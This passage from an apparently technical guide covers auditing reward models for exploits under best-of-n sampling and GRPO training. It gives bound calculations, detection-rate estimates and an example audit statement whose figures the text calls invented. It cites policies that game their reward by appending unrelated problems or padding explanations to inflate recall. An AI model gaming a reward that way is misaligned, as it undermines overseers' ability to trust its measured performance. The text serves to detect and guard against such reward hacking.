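A developer who finds no exploits may have missed some. If the developer's method detects only half of them, the bound under best-of-64 doubles to 0.00128, and if it detects a tenth, the bound is 0.0064. Developers can estimate the detection rate by planting known exploits among the responses, but the estimate applies only to exploits of those kinds. For example, a detector built to find gibberish or empty responses would probably have missed the unrelated problems that Rahman and colleagues' policy began appending to its answers.

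The sampling conditions must also match deployment. Raising the temperature, which makes token choice more random, or changing the system prompt can make rare responses more common. Either change creates a different policy for the purposes of the bound, even though the weights stay the same.

### The contents of an audit statement

An audit statement should give enough detail for another developer to judge whether the result applies to a different use. Suppose a company wants to run a mathematics tutor with best-of-64 sampling (the figures in this example are invented).

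| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward model | Version 3, with 8 billion parameters; one score for the whole response, up to 2,048 tokens |
| Policy | June version of the tutor at temperature 0.8, from a different model family than the reward model |
| Prompts | Random sample of students' questions: 300,000 with one response each, and another 2,000 with 64 responses each |
| Optimiser | Plain best-of-n, always returning the highest score |
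| Strengths tested | n = 1, 4, 16 and 64 |
| Gold measure | Answer key; two teachers also graded 200 of the selected responses for clarity |
| Gold results | 62%, 70%, 75% and 77% correct, each within about 2 points; clarity unchanged |
| Exploits sought | Responses that score above a typical correct answer without attempting the problem |
| Detection rate | 190 of 200 planted examples |
| Exploit bound | None found in 300,000 responses; below 0.00068 under best-of-64 with 95% confidence, if the detection rate is 95% |
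| Not covered | Larger n, training against the reward model, other subjects, other kinds of exploit |
| Reasons to repeat the audit | A new policy, reward model or temperature, or a change in the questions students ask |

The statement includes a second gold measure because a single overall score can hide an exploit. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their trained policies on real access rules, the policy that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest overall score, 0.779. Reporting precision and recall separately revealed the padding. The policy named nearly every feature, which gave it a recall of 0.965, but its precision tied for the lowest of any policy.

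If the company trained the tutor with GRPO instead, the audit would give the strengths tested as numbers of training steps, and the exploit bound from the starting policy would no longer apply. The audit would also need to state the learning rate, the KL coefficient, the number of responses per prompt, and any gradient clipping or checks during training. Gold results should come from regular checkpoints in several runs, including checkpoints after the best one. The audit should also state the last step tested, because the verdict-only judge that Rahman and colleagues used seemed sound until about step 400 and then collapsed.
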